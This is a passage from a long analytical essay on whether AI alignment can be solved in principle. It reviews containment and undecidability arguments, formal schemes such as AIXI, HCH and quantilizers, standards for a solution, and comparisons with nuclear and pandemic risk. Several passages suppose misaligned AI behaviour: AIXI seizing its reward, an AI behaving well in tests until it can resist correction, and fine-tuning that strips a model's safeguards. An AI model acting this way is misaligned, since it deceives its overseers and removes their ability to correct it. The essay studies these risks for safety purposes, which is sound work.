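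### Whether the true model is in the set

The pessimistic agent, the pessimistic imitator and the harm predictor all need the truth to be among their hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter regard this requirement as harmless if the hypotheses include every world that a program could simulate. That is reasonable for an agent outside the world. But a real agent is part of the world, and as with AIXI, none of its models can contain an exact copy of the agent. Strictly, then, the hypotheses include neither the true world nor W_E, which the proof constructs from the true world.

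A model that is nearly right might still protect people, but that doesn't follow from the theorem. To do so, the model would have to be nearly right about situations the agent has never encountered, including those where the agent's actions change its own hardware.

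## Proofs that an aligned superintelligence exists or cannot be verified

The theorems about cautious agents apply to particular designs. Other arguments cover every possible program. They involve three claims that are easy to confuse: that an aligned superintelligence is possible, that someone could specify one, and that someone could check whether a given program is one.

Suppose that an aligned superintelligence exists and that someone has a test which it passes and no misaligned program does. With unlimited computing power, a computer could then test programs in order of length and run the first one that passed. That search would itself be a specification. The test would have to recognize only one aligned program, not all of them.

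### A table of good responses

In 2024 the pseudonymous writer Roko offered a five-step proof that an aligned superintelligence is possible in principle, without saying how to build one.

1. Consider the outcomes that a group of human advisers could bring about by following a list of instructions, with some room for error.
2. No list needs more bits than there are neurons in all the human brains on Earth, which is roughly 10^21. There are therefore only finitely many lists, and finitely many outcomes.
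3. If people can rank these outcomes consistently, at least one of them is as good as or better than every other.
4. Advisers who bring about that outcome do so by responding to what they observe. A finite table could list their response to every possible series of observations.
5. A computer that looked up its responses in the table would do what the advisers do, and so reach the same outcome.

If the advisers' observations came to only 1,000 bits, the table would need 2^1000 rows, or about 10^301. A large enough finite computer could hold it, so the argument doesn't need a hypercomputer. Roko said he didn't know what would follow if infinite computation were available, because the proof relies on people and machines both being finite.

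A small example shows how little such a proof reveals. A machine that receives one of four signals and answers yes or no to each has 2^4 = 16 possible tables of answers. If we can rank the tables by their results, one must be at least as good as the rest, but the proof doesn't identify which one.

#### Replies to the proof

The table may not be a superintelligence. Somebody who thinks superintelligence always makes the world worse could accept all five steps and conclude that the best table does nothing. One commenter parodied the proof as supposing that we have achieved the best possible outcome, then calling whatever got us there a superintelligence. Roko answered that any computation that achieves the best possible outcome for you is a superintelligence, and asked what other property anyone wanted. The commenter wanted it to be more intelligent than any human in some reasonable sense.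 This objection succeeds, because a table that copies human advisers achieves only what they could have achieved.

The discussion produced a better argument, which is that a machine better than people at every task should also be better at restraint. It could work out what a wise group of advisers would do and then do that, or do nothing where that was best. One persistent critic of the proof accepted this informally, but only for a weak kind of alignment, in which the machine doesn't make things notably worse. A related proposal involves machines whose outputs nobody could distinguish from those of particular people, even with 10^35 computing operations. A large organization of such machines might be superintelligent and as well-meaning as its members, but this assumes, like HCH, that an organization of good workers will itself be good.

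Critics also objected that the proof is about reaching a state, whereas people want a lasting process with certain properties, such as safety while an AI keeps improving itself. Roko replied that the same argument works for processes. It does if the processes last for a limited time, because there are then finitely many of them. If they can go on forever, there may be infinitely many, and an infinite set need not have a best member, just as there is no largest number. He could settle for a process that is good enough, but he would have to show that one exists.

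The ranking in the third step is doubtful too, since people's preferences may be incoherent. Roko regards this as a separate problem, because he defines alignment as turning a given ranking into actions. If people merely cannot compare some outcomes, we can still conclude that any finite set of outcomes contains one that no other beats. Even this weaker conclusion fails if their preferences are circular.

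Another commenter pointed out that a real computer takes time and gives off heat, so it affects the world through more than its answers. Roko replied that he had proved the existence of a mathematical object, and that a compact approximation would give off less heat than a team of advisers. But the objection applies to effects of any size, because the right entries in the table depend on what the machine running it does to the world. This is the problem of embedded agents again.

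Roko claimed only that machines can reach any state that people can reach, and did not explain how to find the table. His proof is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that being a machine rules out good results, but it gives a designer nothing to build.

### A constructive sketch and its search step

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, replied with an outline of how to build an aligned superintelligence. The machine models people and the world accurately and keeps track of its own uncertainty. It predicts how desirable a representative sample of people would call each possible state of the world. It gives less weight to people who are drunk, ill or otherwise impaired, and adjusts for how people's views would change if they learned more. It then averages these views, adds up the result over everyone alive and over time, lowers each state's score for uncertainty, and searches for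 the best state. It repeats the process as it learns.

A critic objected to the search by comparing it to choosing a childminder. Picking the best of 20 local childminders is probably fine, but picking the best arrangement of matter that fits into eight cubic meters is very dangerous, because most such arrangements are nothing like a childminder.

Dearnaley answered that the markdown should grow with the size of the search. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and the machine's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 20 will seem about 1.9 better than it is, and the best-looking of a million about 4.9 better. Dearnaley measures the search in bits. Choosing among 20 childminders takes just over four bits, while choosing among all the arrangements of matter takes a large multiple of Avogadro's number (about 6 × 10^23).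 For a search that large, the markdown would confine the machine to things it understood extremely well.

This is the right correction for errors whose size and pattern the machine knows. It doesn't help if the machine is confidently wrong about some kind of object, and a larger search is more likely to find an object of that kind. The critic preferred to start with human candidates and narrow them down with interviews and drug tests, which is safer but gives up most of what a superintelligent search could add. The sketch also leaves several things undefined, including which states of mind count as impaired and how to average people's views, so it isn't yet an effective specification.

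### Why no test works for every program

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, concerns properties of what programs do, not properties of their text, such as length. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has the property. "Never gives a harmful output" is one such property, provided "harmful" is defined exactly.

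Take three programs that control the floodgates of a dam.

- **Greeting** prints "hello" and stops. Anyone who reads the code can see that it is safe.
- **Fermat** searches for positive whole numbers that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than 2, and opens the floodgates if it finds any. It is safe, because no such numbers exist, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove this.
- **Contrary** runs a proposed safety test on its own code. If the test answers "safe", it opens the floodgates. If the test answers "unsafe", it prints "hello" and stops.

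A test that worked for every program would have to settle Fermat's problem, and every similar problem, from the code alone. Contrary shows that this is impossible. Whichever answer the test gives about Contrary is wrong, and if it never answers, it has failed. Anyone can write a version of Contrary for any test.

Yet people can sometimes prove that Contrary is safe. If they know that the test never calls a dangerous program safe, they know it will never call Contrary safe, so the floodgates will stay shut. The theorem therefore allows a test that accepts a program only when it finds a proof of safety. Such a test rejects some safe programs, but it would be enough for the search through all programs if a proof of safety existed for at least one aligned superintelligence.

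#### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no procedure can contain a superintelligence by blocking exactly its harmful actions. It describes a program that runs any given program T on an input I in isolation and then does something harmful. The harm occurs if and only if T stops, so a general test for harm would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The argument also assumes that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. The paper says we can hope at best for a test with an arbitrarily small but positive error rate.

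*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies that engineers need to understand particular programs, not every possible program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

This reply is incomplete, because a single program can be as unpredictable as all programs together if it runs whatever anyone gives it and acts on the results. CSER fills the gap by rejecting the assumption that a superintelligence would work this way, since engineers can build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but people have reasons for the calculations they choose to do. An AI could likewise be capable of running any program without running programs unchecked.

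Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this, arguing that methods for proving programs correct work only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as train schedules, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not work within those limits. This is a serious practical doubt, but it doesn't follow from Rice's theorem. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* has the same gap between theorem and conclusion. It uses the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. These theorems imply that some questions about a powerful enough system have no general method of solution, but they don't imply that the question of its safety is one of them.

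#### Building from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem and recommend building AI systems that are provably aligned from the start. Designers would start with a finite set of parts that have the desired property and combine them using operations that preserve it. Every system built this way also has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

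Their standard of alignment is a judge, a program that approves or rejects each output given the input. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of steps, so it always stops. If its inputs are L bits long, a computer can run it on all 2^L of them and use the judge to check every output. For 1,000-bit inputs this means about 10^301 cases, which is too many for any real computer, though a large enough finite one could check them all. Filtering the outputs takes less computation. Whenever the judge rejects one, the system substitutes a harmless reply that the judge approves.

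The guarantee can fail when somebody puts the network in a loop, as when a language model acts as an agent. Each step ends, but the whole process may not. The judge has also assessed only single outputs, and a series of individually harmless purchases can supply the materials for a bomb. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to reach a final state within a limited number of steps, for example by using a counter. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), suggests that there should be only about 2^5 = 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one.

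Melo and colleagues also claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable, but this is true only if the inputs are limited as well. For example, a program could take any four positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, and give a harmful output if aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. It would halt on every input, but knowing whether it ever does harm requires a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that making alignment decidable does not make a system aligned, and they write that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

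#### What a hypercomputer would change

A vast finite computer can check any smaller one. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so if it runs for more steps than that without outside input, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. But the checker must be much larger than the machine it checks. Melo and colleagues point out that checking the checker would take a still larger machine, and so on without end.

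A hypercomputer could check any ordinary program of any size. Given a program and an exact definition of harmful outputs, a designer would write a second program that runs the first on every input, for longer and longer, and stops if it finds a harmful output. The hypercomputer would then determine whether the second program ever stops, so Rice's theorem would no longer be an obstacle. A stronger guarantee, such as that a program will eventually answer every question, would require a more powerful hypercomputer.

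As with the halting problem, though, the test would not cover an AI that itself used the hypercomputer, such as AIXI. The test also takes a definition of harm as an input, so if that definition is wrong, the hypercomputer will reliably test for the wrong thing.

### When people cannot understand their options

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, doubts that people could give a superintelligence sensible instructions even if it were willing to follow them. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines that ants had somehow managed to align humans. He assumes that the ants stay roughly as they are, and that success means doing what the ants want by their own concepts. His fictional memoirs of ant-aligned humans describe several arrangements:

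| What guides the humans | What happens |
|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | They build bridges and kill anteaters, but do nothing about a disease that destroys colonies |
| Satisfaction from killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| A rule that they may only give advice | They report food and predators, but cannot explain a fungus |
| A rule that ants must recognize every action | They lead infected ants away, but may not make an antifungal drug |
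| A rule that the ant hill is sacred | They fill other planets with humans, all to protect ants that never leave Earth |
| What ants would want if they understood more | A council debates whether ants would like to travel near the speed of light |

The council resembles coherent extrapolated volition, and Conitzer questions whether it has anything to discover. An ant that understood spaceships would be so different from other ants that its opinion might not count as theirs. He calls aligning a superintelligence "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving all the problems of philosophy.

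The best reply is that people can judge a result without understanding how it came about. An ant cannot understand an antifungal drug, but by its own standards it can be better off in a living colony than in a dead one. A goal about results would therefore permit the drug. Such a goal wouldn't settle whether ants should travel in space, but an aligned agent could leave things as they are on that question. Conitzer allows that people might accept an arrangement that wastes many opportunities, provided they acknowledge the loss. He adds that computer scientists often find good enough solutions to problems they don't expect to solve both fully and efficiently.

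People also differ from ants in having language and science, which may let them follow explanations of things they could not have discovered. Conitzer doubts that this ability is unlimited, citing the trouble people still have understanding quantum physics intuitively. His argument is strong against the idea of a single best future that people would recognize as such, but much weaker against the possibility of a superintelligence that does a great deal of good by standards people already have.

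### Whether the problem has an end

Kaarel Hänni argues in the note *alignment is infinite* that no one can ever finish solving alignment. He grants that some smaller problems are finite, such as creating some system smarter than humanity that is safe to create. He counts next year's humanity as such a system, since people will have learned more by then. The large problem is to make things go well as minds keep getting better at thinking, forever. Each new way of thinking brings new dangers and opportunities, and people often cannot understand it until it is nearly in use. Hardly anyone in 1900 could have prepared for the internet, and mathematicians took two thousand years after Euclid to learn some important facts about the axiomatic method. Hänni concludes that no protocol written in advance could be adequate.

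This doesn't rule out specifying an aligned superintelligence, even though any program is a protocol written in advance, because a fixed program can produce thinking that never stops developing. AIXI's formula stays the same while its beliefs change with every observation, and a program that simulated a community of researchers would be finite even if their research never ended. Hänni responds to the suggestion of a finite "Grand Method" by saying that the thinking itself must remain rich and keep developing. That requirement applies to what the program does as it runs, so it doesn't show that the program's text cannot be finite.

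He concedes that AIs could in principle carry on the work indefinitely, although he expects such a future to contain almost nothing meaningfully human. He also grants that a being with unusual values could finish. For example, it might launch simple probes to turn most of the galaxy's planets into diamond, and then have no further reason to become smarter. His claim is about beings who want to keep growing, as he thinks people do. For such beings, his argument weighs heavily against the hope of verifying in advance every decision a superintelligence will ever face. A designer could still specify how it should start and how it should keep learning, but would have to trust it with questions nobody has thought of yet.

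## Whether any of these schemes counts as a solution in principle

A designer needs good reasons to trust a superintelligence's design before relying on it for questions nobody has thought of yet. The table compares the schemes on five criteria: whether anyone can write the scheme as a program, whether anyone can obtain its inputs, whether achieving its goal would be good, whether it works as part of the world, and how strong the argument for it is. No scheme does well on all five.

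| Scheme | Program | Inputs | Target | Inside the world | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Yes, for a hypercomputer | A programming language and a source of reward | Bad: it would seize its reward | No | The formula itself predicts the failure |
| Diamond maximizer | No: nobody can define diamond for an unknown model of the world | Depend on the missing definition | Useful only as a test | The full problem requires it, and nobody has solved it | No complete candidate exists |
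| PreDCA | Partly | A reliable way to pick out the user | Good, if the user has a definite utility function | Designed for it | Theorems about some of the parts |
| Assistance game | Yes, if the game is finite | A correct link between behavior and values | Good, if the link is correct | Not in the standard game | Theorems that assume a sound model of the person |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | No | Undefined | Perhaps good | Unspecified | Informal |
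| Christiano's 2012 definition | The goal, for a hypercomputer, but not the agent | A detailed recording of a brain | Good, if it finds the volunteer and she judges well | Left to the agent | Informal, and the malign prior argument counts against it |
| QACI | Most of the goal, but not the agent | Two computer files | Good, if it finds the files and the researcher answers well | Left to the agent | Informal, and the malign prior argument may apply |
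| HCH | Yes, for a fixed number of levels | A working model of a person | Depends on the person and on how the work divides | Relies on what the person knows | An induction with an unproved step |
| Quantilizer | Yes | A model of a trusted person | Limits harm only while its abilities are modest | Not addressed | A theorem about expected harm |
| Pessimistic agent | Yes | A mentor whom people trust | Avoids new disasters but also new benefits | No | A theorem with strong assumptions |
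| Table of ideal responses | No: nobody knows the entries | Depend on the missing entries | As good as human advisers could achieve | No | A proof that the table exists |

### Pointers to people

AIXI maximizes whatever reward it receives, and the diamond maximizer ignores people. Nearly every other scheme replaces a statement of human values with a pointer to people, meaning a description that picks out a person or group and something about them for the machine to use. An assistance game uses the person's choices as evidence. Coherent extrapolated volition, Christiano's definition and QACI use the conclusions she would reach. HCH uses her work, a quantilizer uses her habits as a standard of what is normal, and the pessimistic agent gives her control when its plans look bad.

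Even if a designer found the right person to copy, a machine that copied her exactly would do no better than she does. Christiano isolates this difficulty in the "easy goal inference problem". The designer has unlimited computation and a table of what a person would do after any series of observations, and must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

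Improving a model usually means making it more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a driver only reproduces her driving. To drive better than she does, the machine needs an account of which of her turns were mistakes, and that account determines how its driving differs from hers. Christiano doubts that such an account would be easier to write than a complete model of human behavior. He also warns against asking what the brain is optimizing, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success.

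The schemes differ most in where the corrections to a person's mistakes come from. In an assistance game, the designer has to supply the account of her mistakes. Indirect normativity relies on the person to find them by reflecting, and HCH relies on copies of her to find them. A quantilizer chooses among things she might do anyway, which is one reason it cannot far outperform her. It doesn't correct her mistakes.

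Relying on the volunteer's reflection moves the dispute from values to method. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that teaching a machine good ethical method is no easier than teaching it values, because philosophers have not agreed on the method either. Christiano's definition partly answers this by leaving the choice of method to the volunteer. A commenter under *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from Stuart* liked the definition for this reason, finding it more agnostic about the nature of ethics than the design in the talk. But the designer still has to choose the volunteer, and that choice affects which methods are likely to be used.

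### Three standards for "solved in principle"

The weakest standard requires only that an aligned superintelligence exist among all possible programs. Wei Dai, who is more pessimistic than either Christiano or MIRI about building one, thinks that even efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist. He therefore doubts that anyone will find a fundamental reason why people can't build them, and expects the obstacles to be a messy variety of practical difficulties. By this standard the problem is probably solved, even without HCH or indirect normativity. But meeting it doesn't help a designer, who needs to know which program to run.

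If even this standard were out of reach, misaligned machines would have a problem too. *Alignment being impossible might be better than it being really difficult* points out that a superintelligence may need to delegate work to other capable agents, for example to control events in many places at once. If no one could align such agents, the superintelligence couldn't rely on them, which would limit its power. The worst case for people is that a superintelligence can solve alignment when they can't. A commenter added that alignment is probably a matter of degree, and that better methods would let an agent delegate safely to more powerful systems.

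Under a stricter standard, a program counts as a solution only if it names every missing input and people could recognize each one if they had it. "A recording of this woman's brain at this resolution" meets the condition, because engineers could check whether they had made one. "The correct theory of human error" doesn't, because nobody knows how to tell whether a proposed theory is correct.

HCH meets this standard if the number of levels is fixed. It lacks one input, a working model of Hugh. A simple loop that asks HCH what to do next turns it from an adviser into an agent. Christiano's 2012 definition only partly meets the standard. It specifies a number for an AI to maximize, but an agent like AIXI maximizes something that depends on its actions and percepts. Such an agent would need a decision theory that connects its own choices with those of the simulated AI that the volunteer examines.

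A designer could avoid this by asking the volunteer for a utility function over actions and percepts, which an extended version of AIXI could maximize. Together, the two formulas would be a complete specification for a hypercomputer, and the main input still missing would be the recording. The combination would keep AIXI's Cartesian boundary between agent and world, so its success depends on whether a solution in principle must describe an agent that works inside the world.

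The strictest standard also requires a convincing argument that the program would do what its designers want. Shannon's chess procedure meets it, because working backward from the final positions proves that no other play does better. Yudkowsky proposes a similar test when he asks whether anyone could write a Python program that would be a nice AI on an impossibly large computer. He answers that nobody knows how. HCH fails the standard because nobody has shown that a tree of well-meaning workers gives well-meant answers. Indirect normativity fails because the definition might pick out something other than the volunteer, and because nobody knows what she would conclude.

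Christiano claimed only that his 2012 definition was "not terrible". That standard depends on which problems people have noticed so far, and four years later he developed the malign prior argument, which counts against the definition.

Christiano's 2021 version, in which each person chooses a successor whose judgment she trusts, has its own weakness. A person far along the chain may discover that something in her past went wrong. If she reports it, the AI will choose a different future and she will never exist, so she may prefer to say that all is well. Christiano has discussed this problem with Dai and conceded that it was not clear how to handle it.

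#### How good people have to be at reflection

Dai and Christiano disagree largely about how good people are at reflection. They discussed an AI that gathers resources while keeping a group of people safe in a box for a hundred years, then gives those people control of the resources. Dai thought about ten thousand of the sanest and most philosophically able people alive might give a reasonable answer in that time. Christiano expected a good enough answer from a single person after a single day, and a better one from a group of ten who had ten days.

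Christiano and Dai set different requirements. Christiano wanted the people to be able to become somewhat wiser without losing their values, since they could then repeat the process. Dai wanted them to be able to solve every important philosophical problem eventually, and to leave their enormous power unused until they had worked out how to use it safely. He asked how many of them would vote to go back in the box if they had no answer after a hundred years.

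History gives some support to Dai's worry. Mathematicians and scientists can correct each other with proofs and experiments, but political and religious beliefs are hard to test and tend to diverge. Christiano's best reply is that people outside the box face the same difficulty, so the box doesn't make it worse. This is a good reason to prefer the box to other ways of settling the future, but it doesn't prove that the people inside would reach a good answer.

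#### A standard for the real world

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith judges a solution by what people have achieved rather than what they can specify. He counts the alignment problem as solved if people have built superintelligent agents, can safely use the agents' main beneficial abilities, and have avoided a loss of control, in which AIs that seek power against the intentions of their users and designers become the dominant actors on Earth.

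He also names outcomes that are neither success nor failure. People avoid the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, and they handle it if they build them but can safely use them only for limited purposes, such as mathematical research. He calls it a "costly non-failure" if people stay safe but don't gain the main benefits of superintelligence. The pessimistic agent would probably lead to this outcome, because it leaves unprecedented acts, including new cures, to its mentor.

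Carlsmith rejects the demand for what he calls complete alignment, in which an AI fully shares the values people would hold after unlimited reflection. He traces the demand to two assumptions, that nothing can restrain a superintelligence or correct it later, and that small errors in its goal would ruin the future. If both were true, its goal would have to be exactly right, but he takes neither for granted. People may be able to limit a superintelligence's options, give it rules such as "don't lie", and keep the ability to shut it down.

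In earlier notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith wrote that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had left him picturing an AI to which people would happily give almost unlimited power. He came to regard this as the wrong standard. He most wants safe superintelligent help with the next steps, including the design of later AIs. No existing scheme meets his standard, since nobody can run one of these programs and get its benefits. But his standard is also an easier target, because an assistant that accepts correction doesn't need a final account of human values.

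The easier target still requires some specification. A designer writing the assistant as a program would have to define correction, honesty and manipulation, and an unlimited search would look for gaps in those definitions. Carlsmith replies that preventing flagrant cases helps a great deal, and that borderline cases often matter less. This is plausible if the machine isn't looking for loopholes, but if it is, the definitions have to withstand its search.

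### Criticism of unbounded analysis

All of these verdicts assume that imagining unlimited computing power is a good way to find the hard parts of alignment. John Maxwell gave the malign universal prior, which affects a predictor that nobody expects to build, as an example of a failure that appears only in that setting. By the test of Wentworth, who writes as johnswentworth, a problem is easy if a designer can avoid it by choosing another algorithm. Wentworth added that if an easier version of a problem seems harder than the original, somebody has made a mistake.

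This test sorts the failures in the table. AIXI-atomic lost track of diamonds because its programmers had written a false theory of physics into it, which another design could avoid. The malign prior depends on a particular way of weighing hypotheses. But any method, fast or slow, that learns only from what people do is left with several explanations that fit their behavior equally well. This ambiguity is therefore one of the best candidates for a problem that is hard in practice as well as in theory.

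Assuming unlimited computing power can also remove difficulties that an AI would face on a real computer. Dai once proposed calling an AI aligned if it would lead to good outcomes when run with infinite computation. Christiano replied that the winning strategy under this definition would probably be to learn accurate emulations of human brains and run them very fast, which is unlike any promising method for real machines. The definition would also ignore how the same AI behaves on a real computer, where its imperfect model of people causes many of the difficulties.

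Christiano suggested the name "asymptotically aligned" for an AI that would choose well with infinite computation and perfect information about its operator. But his definition of choosing well referred to the operator's preferences, a concept he said nobody had yet defined, so the same piece was still missing. Dai thought the idealized definition was still worth having, because researchers who agreed on it could then define alignment for machines that have limited computing power and face competitors.

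A puzzle from the same circle of researchers shows how assuming unlimited computing power can hide other unsolved problems. You may use a hypercomputer once, keep a terabyte of its results, and then run them on an ordinary machine. You also get a perfect statement of human values. One proposed solution searches every terabyte-long program that accepts a utility function and keeps the one approved by the largest number of idealized aligned agents, each judging the program with its own utility function. This would turn an unbounded solution into a practical one, but it requires a recipe for those agents and a statement of human values, and nobody has either.

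#### Whether the theory helps real systems

In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) call MIRI's program one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. The program aims to describe reasoning and decision-making so completely that designers would understand why an agent behaves as it does. Daniel Dewey, a leading critic, had proposed value learners in 2011 and later ran technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a major funder. In 2017, he estimated about a 10% chance that this research would significantly help people build aligned systems. He would have said about 20% if it had no other alignment research to compete with.

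Dewey agreed with MIRI that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfying, and that people should worry about any advanced AI whose workings they could not explain. But he knew of no case where a complete theory of this kind had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. He expected early advanced systems to resemble the neural networks of the time, which researchers had found very hard to describe with such theories. Few AI researchers outside MIRI supported its program. Dewey took this as evidence against the program, although he allowed that MIRI's unusual style and position outside universities explained some of the lack of support.

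Nate Soares replied for MIRI that AIXI was a poor test because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He preferred to judge basic theory by the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, which gave later engineers the right tools and a way to tell whether they were making progress. He also compared early design errors to a 1970s choice about how the C language marks the end of a piece of text, which looked minor at the time but was still causing security flaws decades later.

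Soares's examples show that basic theory can be enormously useful, but they don't show that MIRI's theory will be. Dewey had asked for evidence about MIRI's own program, and Soares didn't offer the kind he wanted. Dewey still supported funding some of the work because few others would pay for it. A comment under *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's highly reliable agent design work* quotes a similar defense, that MIRI's research relies on a combination of assumptions that no other group is exploring. That is a good reason for a few people to work on the theory even if it will probably fail.

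Another criticism is that theory without experiments tends to go wrong. A participant in a debate about pausing AI research compared solving alignment without AI experiments to asking medieval theologians to find the correct theory of physics. Theorems can be proved without experiments, but the comparison does apply to the assumptions behind them. For example, a proof that assumes an agent is outside its world may be correct but have little bearing on a machine that is part of the world and can be unplugged.

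### Success in practice without a formula

Engineers build today's AI models by choosing a network and its training data and then adjusting its behavior with feedback, without writing down the model's goals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the model toward answers that the second network scores highly. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, this method still assumes that a reward or utility function describes human preferences well. Engineers therefore still rely on a utility function, but a network learns it from examples and nobody can read it.

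In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the scientist Michael Nielsen reports that chatbots were often offensive before engineers trained them with human feedback, and that this training made ChatGPT far more polite. Developers have also had some success in training ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to refuse dangerous requests. These results are evidence against the view that nobody can influence an AI's behavior without a formula for human values.

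Christiano has given a reason to expect such methods to go further. An AI needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. He pictures the good-enough interpretations of human preferences as a large crater with the right one at its center. On this view, training only has to get the AI somewhere into the crater, because from there it will ask people what they want and avoid manipulating them, which will gradually lead it toward the center.

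It is much less clear whether the crater exists for a superintelligence. The argument works only if the AI is trying to follow the interpretation it has learned. Whatever its goal, a capable AI would understand that people would disapprove of an action, but it might not care about their disapproval. Training may not settle the matter, according to a comment under *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe*, because the training data also fits kinds of behavior the designers don't want. An AI can therefore do well in training and then do something else in a new situation.

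The safeguards are also easy to remove from models that anyone can download. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made one such model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. This shows that the good behavior was a thin addition to the model's abilities. Because the extra training was deliberate, the result doesn't show that trained models misbehave by themselves.

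Testing can support only a limited claim. Suppose engineers give a model 10,000 randomly chosen requests and see no dangerous response. If the true rate of dangerous responses were 3 in 10,000, the chance of such a clean result would be

(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05.

The engineers can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. At a billion requests a day, that still allows up to 300,000 dangerous responses daily. The calculation also holds only if later requests resemble those in the test. An AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction would pass every test before then.

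If training produced an aligned superintelligence, its code and billions of learned numbers would together be a program. By the relaxation argument, that program would also solve the problem for unlimited computing power. It would meet the weakest standard because it would exist, and the middle one because it would have no missing inputs. It would probably fail the strictest standard, because the argument that it was aligned would rest on tests. Such a success would make a formula unnecessary, but people would have to run the machine before they had a convincing argument that it was safe.

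### Comparison with other global risks

Bostrom called alignment "a technical problem" in a *New York Times* interview quoted by the technology publication Reboot. Some people argue that humanity already knows how to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and dangerous climate change and lacks only the political will, whereas nobody would know how to make a superintelligence safe even if every government agreed to do it.

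The contrast depends on whether a "known remedy" means an action that would remove the danger if everyone took it, or a technique that removes the danger while letting people keep what they valued.

| Danger | What would remove it if everyone cooperated | Whether people could keep what they value |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Dismantling every nuclear weapon | States would lose the deterrent that many of them rely on |
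| Climate change | Cutting net greenhouse gas emissions to zero, which would largely stop further warming | Mostly: clean sources can supply much of the world's energy, but substitutes are harder to find for cement, steel and long flights |
| Pandemics | No single action, though monitoring, vaccines, cleaner indoor air and safer laboratories would reduce the risk | Mostly, but no known defense would stop every possible pathogen |
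| Misaligned superintelligence | Not building a superintelligence | People would lose its benefits unless they found another way to get them |

The claim that AI is the only danger without a technical answer is false, whether an answer means an action or a technique that preserves what people value. There is an action that would answer the danger from AI, and it is simpler to state than the one for pandemics. AI is not alone in lacking a technique, since nobody knows how to keep nuclear deterrence without some risk of nuclear war, or how to protect a connected world from every engineered virus.

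Engineers already understand the equipment that could replace coal plants, and with enough agreement and money they could start installing it tomorrow. Agreement would not enable them to write an aligned superintelligence today, because nobody has a specification that meets even a moderately strict standard. Climate science was once in a similar position. Nielsen recalls that two leading scientists, Arrhenius and Ångström, reached opposite conclusions about human-made warming because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models came only in the second half of the twentieth century. Nielsen thinks the study of superintelligence is still at the stage of simple models.

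#### Is restraint as available as disarmament?

Restraint, like disarmament, needs inspectors and the agreement of almost every capable state, and it doesn't remove the knowledge of how to build what it forbids. Disarmament has partly succeeded. South Africa dismantled its small nuclear arsenal around 1990, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, though those that remain could still destroy any country.

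Restraint is easier in one way, because nobody has to give up a machine that already exists. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that humanity was still avoiding the alignment problem in this sense, though perhaps not for much longer. He also lists other ways to get some of the benefits of superintelligence, such as AIs that do not act as agents, AIs with narrow abilities, and people with enhanced minds. These could reduce the benefits lost through restraint, but some of them might be slow or dangerous themselves.

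In other ways, restraint is harder. A state that gives up superintelligence may lose not only a means of threatening others, as it would by giving up warheads, but also cures, wealth and scientific discoveries. Inspectors can find the large data centers needed to train a powerful AI, just as they can find the specialized plants that enrich uranium. But data centers also do ordinary work, and better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach each level of ability. Inspectors also know what a warhead is, whereas nobody knows exactly which AI would be dangerous. States could choose restraint, but the history of disarmament doesn't show that they would, or that they would keep to it.

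Political will would matter even if somebody solved the technical problem. The leading developer might know how to align a superintelligence but skip part of the work because a competitor was close behind. A developer who did the work properly would still control the superintelligence, and everyone else would have to trust the developer's intentions.

#### Whether alignment would remove the danger

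Nielsen goes further and argues that the main danger would remain even if every superintelligence did what its owner wanted.

1. A superintelligence would greatly speed up science and technology.
2. A deep understanding of nature gives people power to do harm as well as good. Quantum mechanics led to much of modern medicine and electronics, and it also helped lead to nuclear weapons.
3. Among the discoveries still to come, there may be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most of humanity. Bostrom calls the idea that such technologies exist the vulnerable world hypothesis.
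4. Some people would use one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s, and according to a historian Nielsen cites, police found enough sarin in its possession to kill over four million people.
5. One aligned AI may refuse to help them. But militaries, open-source groups and others will build AIs with different limits or none, partly with the same techniques that made the first AI safe.

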